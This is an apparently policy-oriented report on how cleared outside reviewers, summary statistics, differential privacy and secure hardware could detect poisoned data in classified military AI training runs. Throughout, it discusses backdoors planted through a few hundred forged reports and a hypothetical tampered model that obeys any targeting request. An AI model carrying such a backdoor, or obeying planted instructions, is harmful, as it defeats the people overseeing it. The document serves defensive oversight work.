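A second reviewer with the power to withhold approval could face the same problem. Engineers who fear a veto may volunteer less information, and a reviewer with limited time depends on what they volunteer. The committee recommended that designers in future contests get a chance to answer technical criticism before officials hear it. Similarly, a training project's reviewer could discuss a suspicious batch with the engineers and let them explain or remove it before she makes a formal decision. She should keep a record of her original complaint in case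 someone later persuades her to drop it.

For all but a few major reviews, the laboratories also had no written rules on when to hold one or who should take part. Peercy called the process "a bit ad hoc". That may do little harm where managers want criticism, but a program office that doesn't want it could decide that a training run is too small to need a review.

### The auditors of secret contracts

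For decades the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) assigned classified contracts to a separate unit, the Field Detachment, which had about 450 staff in late 2015. Its auditors had clearances and secure rooms, and they didn't work for the programs they audited.

But the programs largely decided what the auditors examined. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2017) audited the unit and found that it learned of a secret contract only when the customer asked for a service, such as approval of an invoice. Staff knew of customers who had not been forthcoming, and of one large contract missing from the agency's annual plan. Reviewers of training runs would need another way to learn that a run exists. For example, the operator of an accredited data centre could report every large training job to them by number, without revealing its subject.

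The auditors saw a contractor's accounts, timesheets and purchases. In some offices, only one auditor had access to a program but the supervisor or branch manager did not, so the unit could not supervise the work as government auditing standards require. If an auditor reviewed a training run under the same conditions, nobody could check whether she had understood the code.

The auditors also lost their computer system. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had approved it only for the office's own compartmented material, but the unit was using it for several customers' secrets. The office withdrew its approval in August 2014, and by January 2017 the unit had found no replacement. Auditors printed documents, issued fewer classified reports and withdrew some requests for classified work. A reviewer could not examine 400,000 reports and a model on paper, so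 she would need a computer approved for every compartment in the dataset.

Most of the unit's cleared staff were meanwhile working on the agency's backlog of unclassified audits. Some had done no classified work for more than three years. DCAA's director disputed the inspector general's finding that the agency was using its people poorly, saying it was unsubstantiated.

The unit no longer exists in that form. Fix (2025), a former DCAA manager, reports in the post *DCAA Says Good-Bye to Its Field Detachment* that the agency has spread most of the unit's work among three directorates that mainly do unclassified audits. GRF CPAs & Advisors' *Reorganized and Refocused*, which draws on a webinar with a DCAA representative, dates the change to 1 October 2025. The same offices may continue the audits for now, but classified work no longer has its own unit to argue for staff.

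### Government tests of commercial models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most relevant technical skill. It tests commercial models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

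The government chooses the evaluators, who can come from several agencies, and the companies take part voluntarily. According to NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the center, developers often hand over models with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see the models' full capabilities. The findings help the companies make voluntary improvements.

It is less clear how much of this testing happens in classified settings. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. Neither statement shows that a classified test has taken place under the new agreements.

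In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which owns the warhead laboratories, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top secret setting to find out whether it would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's engineers, and Anthropic later used the list to help build a filter for conversations about such information. The specialists could therefore pass on a useful result without revealing the secrets behind it. Little public information exists about where this work stands in 2026.

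The evaluators at both agencies mainly study what a model can do, and asking a model questions is seldom enough to expose a hidden trigger. They also test the commercial version, so if the department later fine-tunes it on wiretap reports, their tests can't detect the effects of any planted reports. Still, CAISI staff would be promising second reviewers because they know how to test models and work for a different department from the program office. They would need access to each compartment and the authority to delay a run.

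### Engineers from the company that built the model

Engineers at OpenAI or Google know their models better than any government auditor. They know how the base model behaved before fine-tuning, which tests it tends to pass by accident, and perhaps which other models helped produce its training text. When OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks in February 2026, it said some of its cleared engineers and safety researchers would stay involved.

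Cleared auditors have a conflict of interest because their employer sells the model. An engineer who reports that a flaw in the base model has ruined a training run may lose her company a contract. Her employer will probably propose her for the job, the government will approve her access, and she will depend on both for her next assignment. Like other contractors, she also needs approval before taking SAP material to Congress.

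A cleared auditor may not have an agreed standard to judge the model by. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, numbered P00003, that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. The document calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

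The evidence conflicts on whether the disputed document was the final contract. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the final contract, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. The department later said that the phrase appears in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published the full contract and the released text is heavily redacted.

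The contract's wording would matter a great deal to a reviewer. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers every request to choose a target, no matter who makes it. The engineer may record this as a success if the contract asks for as few refusals as possible, but otherwise it could be a sign that someone has tampered with the training data. Company engineers are therefore poorly placed to give the final approval, though they are very useful as witnesses who can explain the base model to a reviewer.

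A rival company's engineers might do better. The department now has several suppliers, so a Google engineer could check a model that OpenAI built, much as Livermore checks Los Alamos's work. But the two laboratories belong to one government agency, while Google and OpenAI compete for the same contracts. OpenAI would hesitate to show a Google engineer its training code, and the department would have to wonder whether each complaint reflected a flaw in the model or Google's interest in winning the contract.

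### How much can one person read?

Suppose the program office admits the machine-learning engineer from the submarine example and lets her read any of the 400,000 reports. Experiments suggest that 250 planted documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor, so suppose an enemy has planted 250 of the reports. Let n be the number of reports that she reads at random, and r the chance that she recognises a planted one when she reads it. Her chance of catching at least one is approximately

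P = 1 − (1 − r × n/400,000)²⁵⁰.

If r is 1, the formula gives the chance that her sample contains at least one planted report. The last column of the table uses an r of one in ten. That rate and the reading time of two minutes per report are invented.

| Reports read | Reading time | Chance that the sample contains a planted report | Chance that she recognises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67 hours | 71% | 12% |
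| 5,000 | 167 hours | 96% | 27% |
| 11,000 | 367 hours | 99.9% | 50% |
| 37,000 | 1,233 hours | Almost 100% | 90% |

A cleared auditor needs nearly two working weeks to read a sample of 2,000 reports. The sample will probably contain at least one planted report, but she will most likely miss it. She needs about nine weeks to have an even chance of noticing one, and nearly seven years to read everything.

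These chances assume that she has an independent chance of spotting each planted report, which may be optimistic. If one forger wrote all 250 in the same convincing style, she may recognise all of them or none. With a one-in-ten chance of seeing through the style, she could read the whole collection and still miss the attack nine times out of ten.

False alarms add to the auditor's work. If she wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the genuine reports, she will have about 20 to investigate in a sample of 2,000. On average, she will recognise only one planted report for every eight samples of that size, so she will follow roughly 160 false leads for every real one. She may have to ask the program's analysts about a source to clear up each false lead.

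Reading more reports therefore helps little, but good records can help a great deal. Suppose the reports arrived in 40 batches of 10,000, and all 250 planted ones are in a single batch. If she reads 50 reports from each batch, 2,000 in total, she still has only a 12 per cent chance of recognising a planted one. If a log shows that a contractor changed one batch shortly before training, she can read 2,000 reports from that batch alone. Her chance rises to about 99 per cent if that batch contains the planted reports and she judges each report independently.

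An AI auditor could read all 400,000 reports much faster than the engineer and pick out a few hundred strange ones for her to read. It would have to run inside the secure facility, and the AI auditors in published experiments still missed many attacks. The engineer could also test the finished model for signs of the same problem.

### Who can take the reviewer's access away?

A reviewer who finds a serious fault may delay a project that matters to many people. If those people control her access to the program, they can remove her without answering her objection. This can happen even when they act in good faith, because a manager already annoyed by a reviewer may sincerely come to see her questions about sources as a security problem.

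In January 2026 the Air Force weakened one protection against this. Federal News Network's *Air Force ends hearings for SAP appeals, raising due process questions* reports that people who appeal the loss or refusal of SAP access no longer get a hearing, in person or by video. The deputy director of the service's SAP central office now reviews the documents and decides. The person can then appeal to the director of the same office, whose decision is final.

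Dan Meyer, a lawyer quoted in the article, said the memo didn't make clear whether people can see the accusations against them and reply in writing. If so, the change may be fairly harmless. If officials decide from the security file alone, a reviewer may never find out what she is supposed to have done. The change covers service members, civilian employees and contractors, and there is no sign that the Air Force had reviewers of AI models in mind. It doesn't bind the other services.

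Reviewers could be better protected from removal without being guaranteed continued access to secrets they have mishandled. If a reviewer brings a phone into a secure facility, for example, the program should be able to suspend her immediately. But an official outside the program's chain of command should decide whether to remove her permanently, and the inspector general should be told of every such case. The training run should also wait for a replacement, so that a manager can't get around a difficult reviewer by suspending her in the final week.

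### Working without colleagues

An engineer auditing a model who sees an odd pattern in its errors would normally describe it to a colleague, who might recognise it at once. If she is the only outsider with access to the compartment, she has to work it out alone or ask the people whose work she is checking.

British special advocates have worked under a similar restriction since the late 1990s. They are security-cleared barristers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person may not attend, for instance when the government wants to deport someone on secret evidence. A special advocate can speak freely with the person until she reads the secret evidence. After that, she normally needs the court's permission to communicate with the person about the case, and the government can object.

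This can make an able lawyer much less effective. If the secret evidence places a man in a certain town on a certain day, he may have an alibi, but his advocate can't ask him where he was. Special advocates have also complained for years that they have no practical way to call their own expert witnesses. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the details stay secret.

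A program office could give an engineer reviewing a model the same kind of summary. Without mentioning ships, the engineer might then ask colleagues why a model that sorts images into classes confuses two of them only after a certain filtering step. Many questions about code could be asked this way, unlike almost all questions about whether an informant is lying. The reviewer would also need someone like the judge in a British hearing to settle disputes over what the summary must contain, because the program office will prefer to release nothing.

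Admitting two reviewers instead of one would be simpler. They could discuss everything inside the secure facility, and a manager would find it harder to wear both of them down. However, one more person could leak, and the added risk depends heavily on how small the compartment already was.

### A standing pool of reviewers

The department could also keep a permanent group of reviewers and assign them to training runs. Its members would already have the necessary clearances and vetting. They would report to an office with no training projects of its own, which would choose who reviews each run so that a manager could not pick a sympathetic reviewer. Seeing many projects would also teach them what a normal dataset looks like.

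Nuclear weapons provide a partial precedent. A team of retired weapons experts reviews the condition of the stockpile every year for the head of US Strategic Command, which would direct the use of the weapons in a war. The National Academies called this the only standing technical review of a weapon it knew of. Members of the Academies' committee who had taken part found it very valuable, although it does not go as deep as a review by working designers. Retired experts have little to fear from a program manager. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and an engineer who retired five years ago has never worked with the models the department now uses.

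The pool of reviewers might not need to be large. Suppose 60 secret training programs each do one run a year, and two reviewers spend 200 hours each on every run. That is 24,000 hours a year, or the work of 15 people who can each spend 1,600 hours on reviews. These figures are invented, and programs that retrain their models every month would need many more people. But 15 is a small number for a department of this size, and finding them looks easier than persuading 60 program offices to admit them.

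The program offices would object to such broad access, which would also give foreign intelligence services a short list of people to recruit. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.1 per cent per person a year, the chance that at least one of the 15 reviewers leaks in a given year is about 1.5 per cent. If every reviewer could enter all 60 programs, one leak could expose them all, and an average of 0.9 programs would be exposed each year.

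The risk falls sharply if reviewers enter a program only when they have a run to check. Each would then see eight programs a year, and the average would drop to 0.12. But reviewers remember what they have read after their access ends, so each will know more secrets over time if they move to new programs every year. If they return to the same eight, the damage one person can do stays limited, but they may grow too friendly with the engineers. A compromise would be to move reviewers every few years within a group of related programs.

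The Field Detachment's record gives program offices further reason to be cautious. The Department of Defense Inspector General found papers from different SAPs in the same safe drawers. The unit kept no reliable list of which auditors had access to which programs, and some former employees had never been formally debriefed. None of the employees in a sample of fiscal 2016 training records had completed the required annual course on SAP security. The unit's leaders had also failed to correct deficiencies found in a 2012 inspection.

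Better management could fix most of these faults. A pool of 15 reviewers is much easier to track than an organisation of 450, and its members could do all their reading on machines that the programs control, so that they never carry papers between compartments. They would still have to record their findings, and a file that lists the weaknesses of 60 secret models would be a tempting target. Each program would therefore have to store the findings about its own model, and the pool's office would keep only a list of which runs its members had approved, refused or not yet seen.

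## What can summary statistics tell a reviewer who may not see the data?

A program office that refuses to admit the machine-learning engineer to its compartment could still send her a summary of the data. Without reading the reports, she could learn how many came from each source, which languages they were in and how many the office had added since the last training run. Among people qualified to review the data, far more might be allowed to see such a summary than the reports themselves. The summary can reveal that the data is lopsided or was carelessly assembled, but it would almost certainly not reveal a few hundred planted reports if an enemy had spread them out.

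### Datasheets

The idea of a standard description comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). Electronics makers supply each component with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results, and the paper proposed the same for datasets. A dataset's makers would answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling, suitable uses and maintenance.

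Several of these questions concern faults that a model reviewer looks for. The creators must state whether the data is a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. An office that trained a sonar model only on recordings from calm seas could not answer truthfully without disclosing this. The creators must also describe known errors and redundancies, explain how they validated the data, and state whether they kept the raw version after cleaning it.

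A datasheet depends on the honesty of the dataset's creators. Gebru and colleagues write that it is not meant to prove what a dataset contains, or to track its provenance or versions. They also want people to write datasheets by hand, because the effort should make them think about their choices. A reviewer of a secret project needs figures that a program has counted from the files, in the same form for every run.

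Later templates come closer to this. *Data Cards* (2022) has separate fields for each collection method, its source and its dates, and it lists "artificially generated" as one method. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already cover some of the information that matters for security and need only a few more questions. The expanded datasheet may be enough for a company that trusts its own staff, but a second reviewer can't assume that the answers are true.

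### Which faults each figure would reveal

| Item in the summary | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by source | A source that supplies far more than its share | An unreliable source that supplies little |
| Counts by date, language and topic | One-sided selection, such as no reports from winter | Gaps in anything the office does not count, such as sea state |
| Agreement between labellers | Careless or confused labelling | A mistake that all the labellers make |
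| Near-duplicates | A passage that the model may memorise | The same story retold in new words |
| Records of origin | Who, or which AI model, wrote, translated or labelled each batch | A forged record, or a forger inside an honest source |
| Changes since the last run | A batch that someone added or altered late | Faults already in the older data |

Counts by source would have shown how heavily the American claim about Iraq's mobile weapons factories depended on Curveball, but not that he was lying. The items in the table would not reveal instructions that change whom a model obeys unless the office also searched the reports for commands and stated how many it found.

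Label agreement needs care. Suppose that 90 per cent of the ships in a set of photographs are frigates, and that two bored analysts each write "frigate" on a random 90 per cent of the photographs without looking. They will still agree on 82 per cent. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the analysts agree on 91 per cent, κ is only 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. A reviewer who saw just the 91 per cent would probably have been satisfied.

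### Europe's public summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, but it exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes the form companies must fill in.

The form is coarse. For text, a company ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If each of the 400,000 reports in the running example had 500 tokens, the collection would total 200 million tokens and fall in the lowest band. Adding another million reports of the same length would leave it in that band.

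Companies must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content taken. They need to name third parties' private datasets only if these are publicly known, and they don't have to give the exact mix of sources. The European Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. The Commission mainly wanted to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, which doesn't require finding a planted document.

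One field requires a company to identify the AI models that produced any synthetic training data. This information would be very useful to a reviewer of a secret project, because a model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when the text looks harmless.

The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works are in the data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that keep training a model must normally update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. An office that fine-tunes a model every month would need a new summary each time.

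Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. They drew up a checklist of 242 items because the AI Office had given no guidance on how to judge a summary's quality. They also warned of summaries written in bad faith, with empty fields or ambiguous answers. Enforcement was due to begin only in August 2026, so more companies may have complied since. A program office would have as much reason as any company to disclose the minimum, and there would be no copyright holders to complain.

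### Looking for 250 reports in 50 topics

Suppose the program office gives the engineer a much more detailed summary than the European one. The office sorts the 400,000 reports into 50 topics of about 8,000 each and sends her the count for every topic. As before, an enemy has planted 250 of the reports to create a backdoor.

The counts would vary from run to run even if nobody interfered. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its average, so here it is √8,000, or about 89. An enemy who spreads the 250 planted reports evenly adds five to each topic, too few for anyone to notice. Putting all 250 into one topic raises its count by 250/89, or 2.8 standard deviations.

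Even the concentrated attack is easy to miss. Suppose the engineer knows each topic's average count from many earlier runs and questions any topic whose count is at least 250 above its average. She will notice the affected topic only about half the time, because ordinary variation is as likely to lower its count as to raise it. With 50 topics, she will also raise a false alarm in about one clean run in eight. If 2 per cent of runs contain a concentrated attack, only about one alarm in 12 will be real.

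If she has only one earlier run to compare with, both counts vary, so the standard deviation of their difference is 126. Some topic would then rise by 250 or more in about seven out of ten clean comparisons. Real intelligence reporting is also much less regular than in this model. A crisis can double the reports on one country in a week, so an extra 250 would attract no attention.

Counting only the new reports works much better. Suppose that 380,000 of the reports were already in the previous dataset and the office has added 20,000, or about 400 per topic. The standard deviation of the new count per topic is 20, so 250 reports planted in one topic would raise its count by 12.5 standard deviations. If they were spread evenly across topics, they would still add only five per topic, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

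A table that also separated the new reports by source would make it harder for an enemy to hide false ones. He can choose what his false reports are about, but he may control only one informant. If that informant usually sends ten reports a month and suddenly sends 260, the engineer should ask why. But an enemy who saw the table might learn which informants the United States has, so the office has good reason to withhold it.

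### Hiding a single report

Exact counts can reveal secrets too. Suppose one interview with a defector produces one report on naval crews. Someone who sees the count for that topic rise from 8,002 to 8,003 learns that a new report exists and may guess where it came from.

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit this kind of leak, usually by adding random noise to each figure before release. NIST explained it in draft guidelines in December 2023, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published the final version. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ by one report, and let M be the procedure that produces the summary. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

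Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the summary is almost equally likely whether or not the defector's report was in the data. At an ε of 0.1, including the report can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, because exp(0.1) is about 1.105.

For a count, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. The office adds a random number x, drawn with probability density

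p(x) = (ε/2) exp(−ε|x|).

One report changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the density at any released value by a factor of at most exp(ε), as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

This noise hardly affects the engineer's search because the ordinary variation, with a standard deviation of 89, is much larger. Together they give a standard deviation of about 91, so a topic with all 250 planted reports still stands out by 2.8 standard deviations.

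Repeated releases weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up. A table of all 50 topics uses an ε of 0.1, because each report belongs to one topic. If the office also releases tables by source, date and language, the total for one run is 0.4. According to NIST, a total of up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases. If the office sends all four tables with every run, and the runs use mostly the same reports, the total would exceed 1 on the third run. The office could use a smaller ε for each table, but the figures would be noisier.

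### Secrets that many reports share

Most secrets in a compartment do not depend on a single report. A wiretap may produce hundreds of reports, and differential privacy as defined above protects each report but not the wiretap itself.

NIST illustrates the problem with a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the stand protects each sale separately, someone who knows what everyone else bought may be able to tell whether that customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. The remedy is to protect all of one person's purchases together. For intelligence reports, this means protecting everything that came from one source together.

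Protecting a whole wiretap takes much more noise than protecting a single report. For two datasets that differ by k reports, the limit in the definition becomes exp(kε). For a wiretap with 250 reports and an ε of 0.1, that is exp(25), or about 72 billion, which is effectively no protection. To protect the whole wiretap as well as it protected a single report, the office would have to make the noise 250 times larger. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 3,500, on a count of 8,000.

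At that level the engineer would learn very little about any topic. The formula treats 250 reports from a genuine wiretap the same way as 250 enemy forgeries, so enough noise to hide one set also hides the other. Someone who knows the sources would have to decide which ones the office is willing to expose a little.

Some secrets would remain in the data even if any one source were removed entirely. For example, a wiretap, a satellite and an informant might all report that a shipyard has fitted a quieter propeller. Noise can't conceal this if one of the 50 topics is called "quieter propeller". The office would have to use a broad name such as "ship design", which would make the table less informative.

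### When the summary is itself classified

American secrecy rules also limit what can leave the compartment. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires anyone who summarises classified information to carry forward the relevant markings to the summary. A cautious security officer could therefore decide that a table of counts from wiretap reports belongs in the wiretap compartment.

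Under section 1.7(e) of the order, officials may also classify a collection of facts that are unclassified one by one. They may do this if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal test for classification and that the separate facts do not reveal. Suppose that officials would be happy to release any one of these lines:

- The dataset contains 300 telephone intercepts.
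- The dataset contains 300 reports about a certain shipyard.
- The earliest report about that shipyard dates from March.

Read together, they suggest that the Americans began tapping a telephone at the shipyard in March.

The same order supports a reviewer who wants the summary. Whenever practicable, officials must prepare material at the lowest possible classification level or move the classified part into an addendum. If there is significant doubt about the right level, they must choose the lower one. They may not classify information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. People who lawfully hold information can challenge its classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but a reviewer who has never received the summary cannot bring such a challenge.

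The summary can be useful without being public. If an official released it from the compartment but kept it classified, the office could show it to any suitably cleared engineer who needed it for her work, without reading her into the compartment. For a compartment with 12 members, this would make it much easier to find a qualified reader.

### A list of nuclear warning signs

Organizations have shared useful material without revealing the secrets behind it before. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that Anthropic had built from the agency's list of warning signs about nuclear weapons. The program sorts conversations into harmless ones and possible attempts to learn how to build a weapon. The agency could not show its weapon secrets to Anthropic, which did not want to show the agency its users' conversations.

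Anthropic explains that the agency supplied example prompts as well as the list. The company used them to generate more than 300 artificial test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on the test prompts and sent the agency the scores. NNSA experts checked the scores against the correct labels, and the company refined the classifier and repeated the process.

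In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. If these figures all come from one set of about 300 prompts, only about 80 of the prompts were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent.

Real conversations did prove harder to classify. The classifier flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, and another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had to correct it. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate for real use.

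A program office could borrow the method by having its analysts write a few hundred invented reports with the same layout and jargon as the real ones. The engineer could then use them to test the office's filters and labelling software. She might find that a filter deletes every report with a Cyrillic name in the title. She could not find a planted report this way, because the analysts could only imitate one they already knew about.

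The nuclear project also had the advantage that the agency keeping the secrets was checking somebody else's work and wanted the errors found. A training review would lack this advantage because the office keeping the secrets would be describing its own work.

### Who should do the counting?

If the program office produces the summary, it can omit an awkward batch or resend last month's figures. It can also make honest mistakes. An engineer might count the reports before a filter removes a third of them, so the figures would not describe the data used for training.

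It would be safer for the reviewer to write the counting program herself. She could test it on invented reports and send it into the secure facility, where a member of the compartment who doesn't work on the project would run it. That person needs access to the data but little knowledge of machine learning. If half the members of a 12-person compartment work outside the project, six people could run the program, even though probably none of them is qualified to review a model. A security officer would check the results before they left the facility.

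The reviewer would still have to trust the person who ran her program, unless special hardware could prove that it ran unaltered on the right files. A few simpler checks would make cheating harder. The operator of the data centre could take a digital fingerprint of the dataset when the program runs and another when training begins, and confirm that they match. The engineer could also check that the counts by source and the counts by topic each add up to 400,000, and that the total amount of text fits the computing time used for training.

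Differential privacy makes that last kind of check less reliable. If the office adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each of the 50 topic figures, their sum will typically be off by about 100. The engineer could no longer be sure whether a gap of 200 came from the noise or from an omitted batch. The office could keep the exact figures sealed in the secure facility, where the inspector general's staff could later compare them with the released version.

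## Can secure hardware check the data without showing it to the reviewer?

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. A country that promises to dismantle warheads has to convince foreign inspectors that the objects it takes apart are real warheads, but it can't let them look inside. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), a research project of the two governments, the host must control access both for its own security and to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear states to help others build weapons. Inspectors must also avoid learning anything that would help someone make a bomb. Engineers built devices that examine the warhead for the inspectors, and computer scientists have since built comparable tools for data and AI models. A reviewer could use these tools to confirm which reports a program office used to train a model, but they are much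 less useful for checking whether the reports are true.

### A box with two lights

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result. In the simplest form described by NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, the device compares a detector's readings with preset criteria and displays "pass" or "fail".

Britain and Norway began developing a device to detect fissile material in 2007. They built two prototypes from a joint design, one in each country, according to NTI (2011), an American group that works on nuclear security. A gamma-ray detector sends its readings to a control unit, which shows a green light if fissile material is present and a red light if it isn't. The two countries also rehearsed an inspection in 2009. Norway played a nuclear state, and Britain played a non-nuclear state that monitored the dismantling of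 a mock weapon, according to slides from JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the fissile material.

The host must be sure that the box reveals nothing except the colour of the light, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to always show green. These demands conflict, because the inspector has reason to suspect a box supplied by the host, and the host will worry about a hidden recorder in one supplied by the inspector. Even a jointly built box is a problem after the inspection, because its electronics may still hold secret readings and the host won't want the inspector to take it home for testing.

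Work on the British-Norwegian barrier continued from 2010 to 2015, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues wrote in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that electronic barriers were inherently open to tampering and snooping, and that a version both sides could trust had proved difficult to build.

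### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In their proposal, the claim is that the warhead is identical to a reference warhead the inspectors already trust.

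The host places each warhead in a beam of neutrons. The detectors behind it are filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The bubbles would normally form a picture of the warhead's insides, so the host secretly exposes the detectors beforehand to the reverse of that picture. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way, but only 700 behind a certain part of the reference warhead. The host preloads that detector with 500 bubbles. If the inspected warhead is identical to the reference, every detector ends up with a total of about 1,200, and the inspector sees a flat, empty image.

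A count of 1,200 varies randomly with a standard deviation of √1,200, or about 35. If a fake let enough neutrons through for 900 bubbles instead of 700, the total would be 1,400, more than five standard deviations too high.

The host might try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference warhead. Suppose there are n objects, and all except the reference are fakes with detectors loaded to match. The host gets away with it if the reference happens to receive the only honest set, or if the mismatches go unnoticed. His chance of escaping in one round is at most

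P = 1/n + β(1 − 1/n),

where β is the chance that a test with mismatched detectors still passes. With ten objects and a β of 0.1, P is 0.19, and further rounds reduce it. A cheat also risks giving away secrets, because mismatched detectors leave part of the picture visible.

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on blocks of aluminium and steel under a hood, using seven detectors and a single viewing angle. The system confirmed an arrangement identical to the reference and could distinguish significantly different ones. The test demonstrated the principle but was still far from an inspection of real warheads.

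### Training data has no reference warhead

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the value of this kind of comparison depends on the reference object, or template, being authentic. Inspectors could obtain an authentic template by choosing a warhead from a missile in active service, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes. Both sides would then have to guard it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), which tests another way to compare two objects, treats this joint custody as paramount.

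New intelligence reports have no such template. A program office trains on them because they contain something the older reports don't, so they should differ from any collection a reviewer has already approved.

In an older method of checking warheads, which needs no template, inspectors measure only a few agreed attributes, such as the mass of plutonium and the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The nearest equivalent for training data is a set of agreed statistics, such as the share of reports from each source. These statistics are easier to fake than plutonium measurements, because physics determines what plutonium emits, but a competent forger can give a false report every measurable attribute of an honest one.

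A more fundamental difference is that in arms control the host knows whether the warhead is real, and the inspector has to stop him from lying about it. A program office may fully trust data that an enemy has poisoned. A protocol designed to keep the office honest won't reveal poisoning that the office hasn't noticed.

Comparison with a template is still useful after someone has approved a dataset, because the approved dataset can serve as the template for checking whether the office trained on the same data. Without that check, the approval can be applied to something the reviewer did not approve, as happened with John Yoo's legal opinions.

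### An enclave check, step by step

A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Companies mostly use enclaves to protect their data from the cloud provider that owns the machine. In a classified training project, the program office already has the data and probably the machine too, so the reviewer would use the enclave mainly to make sure that the office ran her test without altering it.

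Suppose the machine-learning engineer from the submarine example wants to know whether any single source supplied more than 5 per cent of the 400,000 reports. A check could work as follows.

1. The office commits to the data. It runs all the reports, together with a secret random number, through a hash function, which produces a short digital fingerprint. It gives this hash to the engineer. Changing one comma in one report would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different dataset with the same one. The random number prevents anyone from using the hash to test guesses about what the reports contain.
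2. The engineer writes the test program. A security officer reads it to confirm that it can release only "yes" or "no", and both sides note the hash of the program itself.
3. The office loads the program into the enclave, and the processor takes a hash of the software as it starts. The enclave creates an encryption key, which the office uses to send in the reports and the random number.
4. The program hashes what it has received. It stops if the result differs from the office's commitment, and otherwise counts the reports from each source.
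5. The enclave releases the answer with an attestation, a record that contains the hash of the program, the hash of the data and the answer. The processor signs it with a secret key that outsiders should be unable to extract.
6. The engineer checks the attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists what she needs to confirm: that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the software is the version she approved, and that the record includes a fresh random number she supplied, so that the office can't reuse an old result.

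Counting reports takes little computing, so even slow hardware could run this check. It would remove the need to trust the person who runs a reviewer's counting program inside the secure facility. Someone would still have to copy the manufacturer's certificates and its lists of processors known to be unsafe onto a classified network with no internet connection.

### When the test involves a language model

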